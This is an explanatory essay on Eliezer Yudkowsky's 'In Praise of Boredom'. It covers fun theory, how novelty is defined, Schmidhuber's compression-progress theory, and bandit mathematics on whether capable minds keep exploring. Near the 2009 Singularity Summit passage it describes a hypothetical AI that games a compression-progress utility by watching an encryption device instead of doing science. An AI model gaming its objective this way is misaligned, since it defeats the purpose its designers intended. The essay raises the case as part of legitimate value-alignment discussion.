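# Yudkowsky's "In Praise of Boredom" and the value of novelty in a posthuman future

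## What the post argues and why it was written

*In Praise of Boredom* is a short essay about what the far future must contain to be worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 18 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then wrote with the economist Robin Hanson. It is now on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded a few weeks later. He claims that a lasting appetite for learning new things is among the very few human traits without which the future would lose most of its value, and that a highly intelligent being could easily lack this appetite.

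The boredom Yudkowsky praises is a preference for a steady supply of new things to learn, not the unpleasant state of having nothing interesting to do. Six days before this post, in *Eutopia is Scary*, he had approvingly quoted the self-help author Timothy Ferriss, who called that state the opposite of happiness and "the enemy".

The feeling of boredom is distinct from the preference for novelty. In an earlier essay, *Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky borrowed a case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a person who can rewrite their own mind adjusts it to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. The carver never feels bored but has also lost the preference for novelty, and Yudkowsky thinks the loss of that preference is what we should worry about.

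### The utopias nobody wants

The post belongs to the Fun Theory Sequence, essays that Yudkowsky wrote between mid-December 2008 and late January 2009 in reply to two complaints about the future. It comes after "Dunbar's Function", which is about the difficulty of living in societies far larger than our ancestors' bands, and was published a day before "Sympathetic Minds", the next post.

In a 1943 essay, "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", George Orwell complained that writers are bad at describing happiness. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's wiki entry *Fun Theory*, he wrote that the Christian Heaven, "as usually portrayed, would attract nobody". He thought secular paradises were no better. He found the Houyhnhnms, the perfectly reasonable horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, dreary and wrote that, like most inhabitants of utopias, they were "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". Yudkowsky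 thought this problem had practical consequences. People who cannot picture a future they would want to live in may lose the will to work for one, and opponents of life extension regularly cite the prospect of endless boredom as if it settled the matter.

The other complaint concerns enhanced minds. If people make themselves vastly more intelligent, every challenge known today may become trivial to them, and if machines meet every need, there may be no challenges left. Yudkowsky had been working on this since the 2002 essay, where he asked "Will eternal life be boring?" and whether we would ever run out of fun. He tried to describe at least one kind of fun that could last for ever, and settled on emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new problems. He ruled out two shortcuts, stimulating the pleasure centre directly and disabling the part of the mind that notices repetition. He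 did not claim this was the only kind of fun, since one inexhaustible kind would be enough to answer the worry.

By the end of the sequence, Yudkowsky had an explanation for why imagined utopias fail, and he turned it into advice in *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary for novelists and futurists dated 26 January 2009. Authors tend to imagine the moment when people hear the good news. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody will ever have to work again, but Yudkowsky asks what a typical day is like for someone who has lived that way for months. Authors also fill their paradises with things people believe they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns. He thought they should aim instead for a "eutopia", a future that is good to live in and not just perfect in theory. He expected a real eutopia to alarm a visitor from our time, much as parts of the present would alarm Benjamin Franklin.

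Novelty is the fourth of the 31 laws. Life should contain experiences one has not had before, preferably ones that teach something, and the supply has to keep pace with the speed at which a person generalises from what they already know. Several neighbouring laws limit how much work novelty can do by itself:

- Challenge (the third law): a better life clears away low-quality drudgery to make room for difficult things worth doing. Removing all effort is a mistake, just as making a video game easier does not always improve it.
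- Continuous improvement (the eighth): each person's life should get better and better over time.
- Lasting consequences (the twelfth): life should not break up into disconnected episodes. Playing "one really great video game after another" does not add up to a life story.

Yudkowsky claims in the boredom post that a future without novelty fails, whatever else it has. He doesn't claim that novelty is enough for a good future, and many other things may be necessary too. For example, a person who plays a brilliant new game every week for ten thousand years gets plenty of novelty, and perhaps plenty of challenge, but that life still violates the twelfth law. Yudkowsky left the problem of meeting all the laws at once "as an exercise to the reader".

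### Means and ends

The post's argument depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values, which Yudkowsky had drawn fourteen months earlier in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Something has terminal value if a person wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if they want it because it helps them get something else. For example, someone who wants chocolate puts their car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket. If they then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they no longer have a reason to drive or to take the keys, because both had only instrumental value.

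Decision theorists make the distinction precise with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* is a sick sister and a dose of penicillin. The terminal values are the numbers attached to the outcomes "sister lives" and "sister dies". An action has no number of its own and gets its worth from the outcomes it makes likely:

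EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and the sum is over all outcomes. Suppose that survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, and that penicillin raises the chance of survival from 30 to 90 percent. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it. If the drug stopped working, it would lose its value, but the sister's life would be as valuable as before.

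The formula describes how an agent can pursue what it wants but doesn't specify what to want, which may or may not include novelty. Suppose there are two ways of spending a day, A, which is worth 10 points on its own, and B, which is worth 8. An agent that simply adds up its days will choose A twice, for 20 points. An agent with a terminal preference for novelty can rank A followed by B above A followed by A, even if it knows that B is worth less on its own and that nothing it learns from B will ever be useful. Both agents are consistent and can maximise expected utility, but they score whole histories differently.

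Yudkowsky uses two extreme imaginary cases. The first is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence. It may be brilliant at engineering and strategy, but everything it does is for the sake of more paperclips. This is his model of a capable mind with simple goals. The second is orgasmium, which is matter arranged only to produce pleasure, with no thoughts, projects or relationships. He uses it as one possible end state for beings who see nothing wrong with a life that never changes.

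### How a means of survival became something people want

If the human taste for novelty does not come from rationality, it needs another explanation, and Yudkowsky takes his from *Thou Art Godshatter*, another essay from November 2007. Natural selection favours the genes that leave the most copies, and in principle it could have produced creatures who cared only about copying their genes. They would eat because they had worked out that food leads to offspring, and would have no interest in sex with contraception.

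Yudkowsky argues that humans are not like that because of how their brains evolved. For millions of years animal brains could learn from rewards but could not reason about distant consequences. They could not work out that fat eaten in autumn would help a child survive the winter. Selection therefore favoured brains that enjoyed fatty and sugary food for its own sake, along with other rewards that tended to go together with reproduction. When our ancestors later became able to plan far ahead, they used that ability to get more of the rewards they already had. They could not have been aiming at reproductive fitness as such, because the concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old. The result, in Yudkowsky's phrase, is "a thousand shards of desire", each of which started as a means and is now an end. His standard example is sex, which people enjoy "even if you use birth control".

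He treats curiosity in the same way. A pure planner would investigate things whenever it expected that to be useful, without needing a separate urge. Humans have the urge because ancestors who had it left more descendants, and he lists "novelty, complexity, elegance, and challenge" among the tastes that humans acquired this way. People now explore because they like it, not just because it helps them survive. This is a plausible account of where the taste came from, though Yudkowsky offers it as a general story about human motives and gives no evidence about novelty-seeking in particular. It also leaves open whether the taste is worth keeping, since a wish for revenge presumably has a similar history.

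### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky opens the post by saying that sympathy, boredom and consciousness would top his short list of human qualities so important that losing any one would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". (Expected value is the average over the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities.) Conversely, he says, if an alien species had independently evolved just these few qualities, humans might even want to be friends with it. He calls making such a list "a fool's errand", because human nature is immensely complicated and nobody knows how the rest of our values would shift if a single emotion disappeared.

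The case for putting boredom on the list comes in pieces through the rest of the post. In order, it runs:

1. Humans want a steady supply of mid-level novelty for its own sake.
2. They have this want because of how they evolved, and rationality does not require it.
3. A powerful optimizer without the want would find the best option available and repeat it.
4. A future made in that way would lack most of what humans value.

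Therefore the preference has to be carried into the future on purpose.

Yudkowsky mostly assumes the first premise. "Mid-level" excludes basic processes such as breathing and very general ones such as reasoning, which nobody should want to tire of, and leaves the activities and experiences in between. To show that people want variety in these, he relies on examples he expects readers to share, chiefly the horror of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time. He concedes that the preference as he defines it is "probably not exactly how our current emotional circuitry of boredom works". He is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, so the premise is less a description of present-day psychology than it looks and more a proposal about which part of our psychology to keep.

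Yudkowsky supports the evolutionary half of the second premise with the story from the 2007 essay. He repeats it in a few lines in the boredom post and adds that evolved aliens "might, or might not" end up with something similar. He argues directly for the other half. Human boredom is one way of getting an agent to explore, he says, and an ideal agent could explore without it. This is his reply to an objection he anticipates, that every agent will sometimes get bored because it has to divide its effort between exploration (trying options to learn how good they are) and exploitation (using the best option it knows). Yudkowsky accepts that every agent has to divide its effort this way but denies that boredom follows.

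He supports the third premise with a thought experiment in which a paperclip maximizer spends more and more of its time making paperclips by the best method it has found, and less and less looking for a better one. He says he "would expect" this, but doesn't claim to prove it. More generally, he writes that without a built-in preference for novelty, exploratory attempts will "usually" have less expected value than sticking with the best policy so far.

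Yudkowsky hardly argues for the fourth premise in the post. He describes several alien civilisations and trusts the reader to react as he does. In one, every citizen spends their whole life replaying the most exciting video game level yet made, perhaps while non-conscious machines search for a better game. In another, a slight change in the colour of the pixels is enough to make a game feel new. A third has collapsed into orgasmium. He also describes a species that craves novelty so much that its members never play a game long enough to get good at it. He rates that civilisation lower too, so he thinks a species can want too much novelty as well as too little. He openly judges all of these civilisations from a human point of view, and coins the label "human::boring", in the style of a programming language, for what is dull by human standards, whatever the aliens think of it. He argued for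 the fourth premise eleven days later, in "Value is Fragile".

Yudkowsky never states the conclusion explicitly, but it follows from the opening list and the purpose of the sequence, which was partly to show how much a designer of powerful AI would have to get right. The conclusion depends on all four premises. A reader who thinks intelligence automatically brings curiosity can accept the first and fourth and still see no need to plan for it. Someone who thinks a perfect hour is just as good when repeated can accept the first three and still find the alien gamers enviable.

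## What counts as new

Someone who wants a steady supply of new things needs a standard for what is new. If a change of colour were enough, a civilisation could play one video game level for ever, changing only the colours, and never repeat itself. Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Novelty*, a December 2008 essay in the same sequence, that an activity is worth a mind's time only while the mind can still learn something non-obvious from it. *In Praise of Boredom* turns this into a definition, and proposes as a first approximation that something is new if it has "a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights".

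Novelty in this sense depends on the learner. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. A person who has never seen anything like it has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place, and that some arrangements can never be reached from others. These ideas are useful far beyond the cube. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but the person learns much less from it, and a larger 4×4×4 cube can't be as surprising as the first. In his usage, an insight makes future problems easier, and it is deep if it applies to many of them.

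Peer, the table-leg carver from Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, is at the other extreme, with 162,329 finished legs in his warehouse. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one leg if he could learn something from it. But Peer learned nothing from the last leg that he had not learned from the previous 162,328, and Yudkowsky says that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

### What is allowed to repeat

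By the learning test alone, breathing would be boring, since nobody learns anything from the next breath. Yudkowsky therefore exempts some very simple activities and some very general ones, and novelty matters in the activities between them. The simple ones have so little room for variation that nobody could avoid repeating them, and other worthwhile activities depend on them. Examples are breathing, cell division and, for a mind that runs on a computer, the switching of transistors. The general ones leave room for an immense number of different activities and are bound up with a person's identity or values. Thinking is his main example. He imagines a physicist who is making wonderful discoveries but gets tired of changing beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe whatever people post on the message board 4chan instead.

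Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever fails the test. The level is neither a basic process nor a general capacity, and a player eventually learns everything there is to learn from it. Recolouring the pixels doesn't help, because it gives the player nothing new to work out.

The hardest case is a conscious version of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It can't see its own workings, so every game seems different to it, with new opponents and strategies. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees that the same routine scores positions, sorts moves and extends the best line in every game. Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence could make every new situation look to him like one more use of the same method. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he already knows in outline how learning works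 and still enjoys learning, and because a mind that can edit itself could exempt its own basic algorithms from boredom or stop perceiving them.

The learning test suggests instead that if nothing in the program changes between games, it never learned anything from them, and they were never new in Yudkowsky's sense, however fresh they seemed. A human player does remember and improve. One commenter on the post similarly argued that the things intelligence discovers are out in the world, so they remain to be discovered even after the process of discovery is understood.

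Several other commenters wanted to replace both exemptions with one rule, that nobody gets bored with a means to an end. Players of *Super Mario Brothers* press the jump button thousands of times without minding, because jumping advances them through the game. The rule covers breathing and thinking, and also driving a car, which is neither simple nor especially general. It is neater than Yudkowsky's scheme, but it seems false of actual people, since plenty of useful work is dull. One defender cited a repetitive job in finance that people keep for the pay, but this shows only that they will put up with boredom. The rule also exempts too much for Yudkowsky's purposes. If Peer's goal is to reach 200,000 table legs, every leg is a means to that goal, and everything a paperclip maximizer does is a means to making paperclips.

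### How different is different enough?

What counts as new depends heavily on the standard of sameness, as Yudkowsky's alien civilisations show. Suppose some aliens play the same game level once a day, changing only the background colour, and count each colour as a new experience. A 24-bit screen can show about 16.8 million colours, so they could play for nearly 46,000 years without a repeat. By the learning test, they would have played only one level and learned nothing new for most of that time.

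Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who are harder to please than humans, and who might look at one day in the life of one person and never bother with the rest of humanity. They would be judging us much as we judge the colour-changing aliens, and here the learning test doesn't clearly favour humans. If these aliens generalise so well that one human day really does teach them everything the others contain, then the other days are not new to them by Yudkowsky's definition. But if they are merely restless, and miss things they could have learned, then by the same definition they are wrong to treat the other days as old.

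Yudkowsky doesn't claim there is a neutral standard for what counts as new. He says two species with similar enough standards might find each other's civilisations worth visiting, because each new piece of alien art would be recognisably good without resembling what they had already seen. So a designer who wanted to preserve human boredom would have to preserve both a general taste for novelty and the human sense of what counts as the same thing.

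### A formula for interest

In the same month as "Complex Novelty", the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a mathematical theory with a similar idea at its centre. As Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains it, learning is a kind of data compression. Someone who finds a pattern in their observations can store them in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short rule that summarises a vast number of observations of falling objects. Data is interesting while the observer is getting better at compressing it:

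I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data and O(t) is the state of the observer at time t. B is what Schmidhuber calls subjective beauty, which rises as the observer needs fewer bits to encode D. I is interestingness, which is proportional to the rate at which B is rising. Suppose a picture takes 10,000 bits to store, and over ten minutes a viewer works out that its right half mirrors its left, which reduces the number to about 5,000. The picture's interestingness over those ten minutes averaged 500 bits a minute. Once the viewer has fully absorbed the symmetry, its interestingness falls to zero, although the picture is as beautiful as before.

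The formula explains why both predictable and random experiences are boring. A viewer in a dark room can soon predict everything they will see, so there is nothing left to compress. A screen of white noise is unpredictable but has no pattern, so the viewer never gets better at compressing it. The recoloured game level is boring for both reasons if the colours are random, because the player already knows the layout and the colours have no pattern to find. Schmidhuber's theory defines interest as a quantity, while Yudkowsky offers only a verbal test. The theory covers only this kind of interest, and Schmidhuber explicitly excludes pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day.

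At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber went further and proposed progress in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that it would lead to something else. The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

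Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The output looks like noise, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it without the key. Once the AI has the key, it can store just the key and a short description of the method, then regenerate the output from them. This saves more than 990,000 bits. The device then repeats the process with another key. An AI that wanted only compression progress would have little reason to study physics when it could watch the device.

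The objection is also a problem for Yudkowsky's own definition, read literally. Each key is learnable and none of the earlier keys reveals it, so every round counts as new. His remarks about the Rubik's Cube suggest a reply. Parity helps with many later problems, while a key is useless after it unlocks one stream, so it hardly counts as an insight. But the definition then depends on how general a lesson is, and Yudkowsky gives no measure of generality.

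### Could the supply run out?

If a new activity has to teach something, a long-lived mind faces a problem that Yudkowsky acknowledges: "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". Nobody can make the same discovery twice, and a more intelligent mind uses up the lessons faster. Taken alone, this would imply that the way to have more fun is to become less intelligent, so that even simple things like table legs are always a challenge.

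He answers that intelligence also makes new problems available. He uses the term "fun space" for the problems that a given mind can learn from and enjoy, which lie between the trivial and the impossible. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy and leave its fun space, while others go from impossible to very hard. For example, someone who has already solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

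Yudkowsky thinks that fun space grows quickly with the size of the mind, though more slowly than the number of problems the mind can represent. He takes the number of problems to grow as 2^N, where N measures the mind's size. For the sake of argument, he supposes that fun space grows only as N^2, which he calls a "ridiculously tiny rate".

| N | N squared | 2 to the N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
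| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

At N = 10, about a tenth of the representable problems are enjoyable. At N = 100, only a tiny fraction are, but there are a hundred times as many enjoyable problems as at N = 10.

Yudkowsky says that even N squared gives "way more fun than you can handle", and rough arithmetic supports him for a single person. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper uses figures of 10^10 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron and at most 6 bits per synapse, for a total of at most 6 × 10^14 bits. If N is that total, N squared is 3.6 × 10^29. At one problem per second, a person would take about 10^22 years to finish, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

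The comparison doesn't show that the supply is endless. Yudkowsky assumed N squared because it sounds pessimistic, and he has no evidence for it. The figure also needs to count only problems that teach different lessons. If most of the problems are variations on a few thousand ideas, a quick learner could exhaust them within a lifetime. One commenter on "Complex Novelty" added that if people could copy insights directly from one mind to another, an insight might have to be new to the whole civilisation to be any fun. The same 3.6 × 10^29 problems would last about 11 billion years if a trillion minds shared them and each used up one a second.

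A mind of fixed size will also run out of new fun eventually, however large its fun space is, so it has to keep growing. If fun space grows with the square of a mind's size, a mind that wants to live 10,000 times as long has to become 100 times as large. Yudkowsky welcomes this growth and expects people to move to higher levels of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of the fun available at their current one.

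But Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that larger minds find no deeper ideas, and that the only new things left to learn in mathematics are facts like 845 times 109 is 92,105. He offers the Busy Beaver problem as evidence against this. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while switching between a fixed number of internal states. The Busy Beaver number for n states is the longest time that any n-state machine that eventually stops can run on a blank tape. No single program can calculate this number for every n. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that there is an infinite series of deep insights, none of which reduces to the ones before it.

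Mathematicians have made progress on the Busy Beaver problem since Yudkowsky wrote. By 2008 they had proved the first four values (1, 6, 21 and 107), but they only believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved that value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs et al., 2025) describes how the collaboration used the proof assistant Coq to enumerate 181,385,789 machines and determine whether each one halts.

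The sixth value is still unknown, but it is far larger than anyone knew in 2008, when the best lower bound was about 2.5 × 10^2879. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), one contributor proved a new bound in June 2025 and beat it nine days later. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, the collaboration's page on the problem, gives the present bound as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a one followed by ten billion zeros. The present bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a third tower of just over eight tens.

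The size of these numbers is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. In the work on the sixth value, one new method settled 113 of the 1,534 machines then undecided as soon as someone applied it, which is what Yudkowsky means by learning using up fun. But the researchers also found a machine, Antihydra, whose behaviour they can't determine without solving a hard problem in number theory. On 30 October 2026, 608 machines were still undecided. Yudkowsky called the Busy Beaver argument suggestive but not conclusive, and he recognised that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

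He also presents Peer as someone who has run out of better things to do. Before he turned to table legs, Peer contributed new results to group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. But a commenter pointed out that Peer's software assigns him new occupations at random, and the passage Yudkowsky quotes supports this reading, so Peer may still have plenty of mathematics left to do. If anything is wrong with his life, it must be that he spends so much of it on an activity that no longer teaches him anything.

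### Do people want novelty of this kind?

Robin Hanson asked in the comments on the boredom post whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring" and not the human one. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they still get money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, in his view they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

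Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance. He asked whether these people eat the same food every day, or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. This is a good answer to the claim that people don't mind repetition, but it doesn't show that they want to learn. Another commenter observed that interest in familiar things returns after a while, so eating strawberries every six months may stay enjoyable indefinitely. A person who rotates between strawberries, blueberries and bananas has variety but may learn nothing.

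Other commenters argued about people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. One suggested that these players notice finer details with each game, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. Another replied that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. Explaining repetition this way also risks making the theory impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that anyone who is happy repeating an activity must be learning something.

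## Would any capable mind seek novelty anyway?

The most common objection to "In Praise of Boredom" is that any mind capable enough to shape the future should seek novelty whatever its goals are, because a mind that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants. If that's right, Yudkowsky's worry is unfounded, and nobody needs to build in a preference for novelty.

The objection conflates two claims. The first is that a capable agent will vary its methods by testing new tools, routes and theories. The second is that it will want variety in the lives or experiences it brings about. Yudkowsky accepts only the first. His alien gamers could explore new methods by having machines search for a better game while they replay the same level.

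Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, which may harvest stars for ages before it makes a single paperclip, searches for improvements less and less because it can use an early one for all the time that remains, while later ones are small and hard to find. *In Praise of Boredom* briefly raises the possibility that people similarly become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

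### A trial worth making once

A small example shows how rational exploration can come to an end. Suppose that an agent wants the largest total payoff over the n rounds it has left. It knows one option that always pays 0.6. It has never tried the other option, which always pays 1 (probability 0.1) or always pays 0 (probability 0.9), and a single trial will show which. The expected totals are:

Never try it: 0.6n

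Try it once, then use the better option: 0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.64n − 0.54

| Rounds left | Never try | Try once |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.80 | 7.78 |
| 14 | 8.40 | 8.42 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 63.46 |
| 1,000 | 600.00 | 639.46 |

The trial loses 0.5 on average, because the untried option yields 0.1 on average and the known one yields 0.6. It also gives the agent a one in ten chance of gaining an extra 0.4 in every later round, which averages 0.04 a round. It takes 13 later rounds to make up the loss, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 14 rounds remain, including the trial itself.

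After the trial the agent has nothing left to find out, so it repeats the better option for the rest of its life, even if that lasts a trillion rounds. Adding more untried options of the same kind only delays this. A long-lived agent would test them until one gave the maximum reward of 1, which would take ten trials on average, and would then stop exploring. So a longer life makes exploring more worthwhile at the start, but the exploring still ends.

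### Noisy and changing payoffs

Mathematicians call such puzzles bandit problems, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In most of them the payoffs are noisy, so one trial of each option isn't enough to show which is best. Suppose one machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An unlucky run on the better machine could mislead the agent, so it has to keep checking.

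Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 how much checking this takes. Any strategy that does well whatever the true odds are must, in the long run, try the worse machine at least about ln(T)/D times in T rounds. Here ln is the natural logarithm and D measures how easily the agent can tell the two machines apart:

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

That comes to about 677 trials of the worse machine in a million rounds, and only about 1,354 in a trillion. Yudkowsky's account therefore needs a small correction, because an agent of this kind never stops exploring completely. But it explores in a shrinking share of rounds, from about one in 1,500 over a million rounds to one in 740 million over a trillion.

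Agents that care more about the near future can stop altogether. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found the best strategy for an agent that values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is a number below 1. The agent gives each option a score, now called the Gittins index, and picks the option with the highest score. The index is the guaranteed payment per round that the agent would find exactly as attractive as trying the option, with the freedom to go back to the payment afterwards. For the untried option in the earlier example, it works out as:

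g = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9γ)

With γ = 0.9 the index is about 0.53, so the agent stays with the sure 0.6. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.92, so the agent tries the new option, even though its average payoff is only 0.1. The index is higher than the average payoff because it includes a bonus for what the agent might learn. This bonus could look like a taste for the unfamiliar, but it disappears after one trial, when the index becomes 1 or 0. In noisier problems, an agent that follows the index can even settle permanently on the worse option, because the expected gain from discovering its mistake is smaller than the payoff it would give up now.

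These results assume that the options stay the same. Suppose instead that the uncertain option has a 1 percent chance of resetting each round, and that each reset gives it a one in ten chance of paying 1 until the next reset. An agent that has just seen it pay 0 should go back to the sure 0.6 for a while. But the longer the agent stays away, the more likely the option is to have improved, and once it starts paying 1, it continues for 111 rounds on average. To maximize its long-run average payoff, the agent should try the option again in the 66th round after each 0 it sees, for as long as it exists. In a million rounds it makes about 14,000 of these checks, compared with one when the options never change.

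So whether the agent stops exploring depends on whether the world keeps changing in ways that matter to its goal. Even in the changing world, the agent repeats one action 65 times between failed checks, and it would stop checking if someone told it when the option had reset.

### The case for boredom as a tool

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on LessWrong, argued that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer was a misleading example. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he called boredom "a universal instrumental value". An agent that keeps sampling one corner of a large unexplored space is searching badly, so a good searcher moves on, and Tyler counts this as boredom whether or not the agent feels anything. He thought the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space, which would take a very long time for an agent that has to do science, build spaceships and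 expand through a galaxy. He also thought much of human boredom works this way, since it varies with the task and people mostly don't tire of food or sex.

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky agreed that ideal agents would converge on one solution to the problem of balancing exploration and exploitation, but said that this solution leads to a future we would consider boring and worthless. On LessWrong he added that the mathematics doesn't produce anything like human boredom. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this without supporting it.

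The bandit results supply some of the missing argument, at least where payoffs are stable. Tyler's example of a gold-mining agent also helps Yudkowsky. The agent would get bored with unprofitable research but never with digging holes, just as the paperclip maximizer never gets bored with making paperclips. Tyler is right that such an agent would abandon methods that don't work, and that its period of discovery could be very long. But his argument only supports variety in methods, and only while better methods are still worth looking for.

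The same limit applies to an argument from efficient search patterns. Some animals appear to search by Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with occasional very long ones. In one standard model, the chance of a move falls with the square of its length, so a move ten times as long is about a hundred times less likely. This pattern is close to the best one for finding scattered targets. One critic of Yudkowsky said that fruit flies and the coast guard use it, and concluded that human boredom approximates an optimal search algorithm, which a superintelligence would approximate even better. But a Lévy flight is a way of looking for something, and a coast guard crew has no reason to continue the pattern after finding the missing boat.

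The critic added that a paperclip maximizer might never run out of interesting mathematics, because its work may involve problems that no single program can solve in general. An opponent replied that the agent could avoid or ignore such problems, and that in games, play often becomes less varied as it approaches perfection. Weak players have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but near-perfect players may have very few. Databases of perfect chess endgames contain moves that win for no reason a human can explain, and little of the strategy that people enjoy studying. Games are small closed worlds, so this evidence doesn't settle what perfect play would look like in a whole universe.

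Competition is a better reason to expect exploration to continue. If rivals keep inventing things, the environment keeps changing, as in the example with resets, and an agent that stops learning falls behind. One defender of this view argued that spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate endless monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that suffer, he said, tend to have larger brains, longer lives and more varied surroundings. He concluded that we should try to keep competition going rather than write a list of human values into a machine.

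Competition would not help if one AI became so powerful that it had no rivals, the case that worried Yudkowsky most. It also doesn't reliably reward flexible minds, since viruses and beetles do very well without them. Where it does reward learning, it rewards learning that helps an agent win. A company can keep reinventing its production line under pressure from rivals and still have its workers do the same thing all day.

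### Curiosity as a calculation

Yudkowsky returned to the question with his colleague Nate Soares in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by separating human curiosity into parts. People have an impulse to investigate, but they also enjoy following it, approve of that enjoyment and value knowledge for its own sake. They may even feel warmly toward a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. The question is whether an effective mind, which needs to investigate, also needs the rest.

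A mind can investigate things without delighting in discovery. It can estimate how useful a piece of information would be, which decision theorists call the value of information, and investigate when that outweighs the loss from investigating. The agent in the worked example did this when it compared a loss of 0.5 with a gain of 0.04 a round. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people who think any capable mind would seek novelty usually assume that a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything.

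An obvious difficulty is that nobody could have calculated the value of some discoveries in advance. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of which oddities are worth investigating is a record of what helped our ancestors. Another mind could study the same record and adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom but checking discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. It could then improve the policy much faster than evolution improves an instinct. They argue that human curiosity is poorly suited to the modern world, since students often find the mathematics of lightning dull although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

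They then ask whether an AI without curiosity would want to acquire it because it is pleasant. They imagine a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but few people would want the pill, and someone who took it might open and close the door all day and never get to the shops. They also imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that it would be glad afterwards if it changed itself to pursue happiness, but it declines because there would then be fewer cubes.

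Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate boredom with an agent that wants to eat cheesecake, values tastier cheesecake more, and can't work out in advance which recipe is best. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy on experiments, without ever repeating a cheesecake. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other 999,999,999 galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found. This answers Tyler's point about long searches, because the agent can explore on a scale far beyond anything in human history and still spend almost all its resources on repetition. The example depends on tastiness staying fixed once the agent has learned it, and on the agent having no built-in penalty for boredom, both of which Yudkowsky and Soares state as assumptions.

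*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes three senses of curiosity: something fun that we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of behaviours that help in understanding the world. An AI will probably need the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value the fun.

A commenter on the post gave reasons why AIs might need even the behaviours of play and exploration less than animals do. Kittens have to play because a cat can't copy its skills into its offspring, but a robot cat could start with the trained network of every robot cat before it. A large fleet of robots could also explore without any curious members. Each robot would commit completely to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed. The fleet would try extremely varied methods this way and learn from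 the results.

### What training might leave behind

The arguments so far concern ideal agents, or agents whose goals are already fixed. They show that a capable mind could do without a terminal preference for novelty, but not that the AIs people actually build will lack one. Yudkowsky's third premise is most open to doubt on this point.

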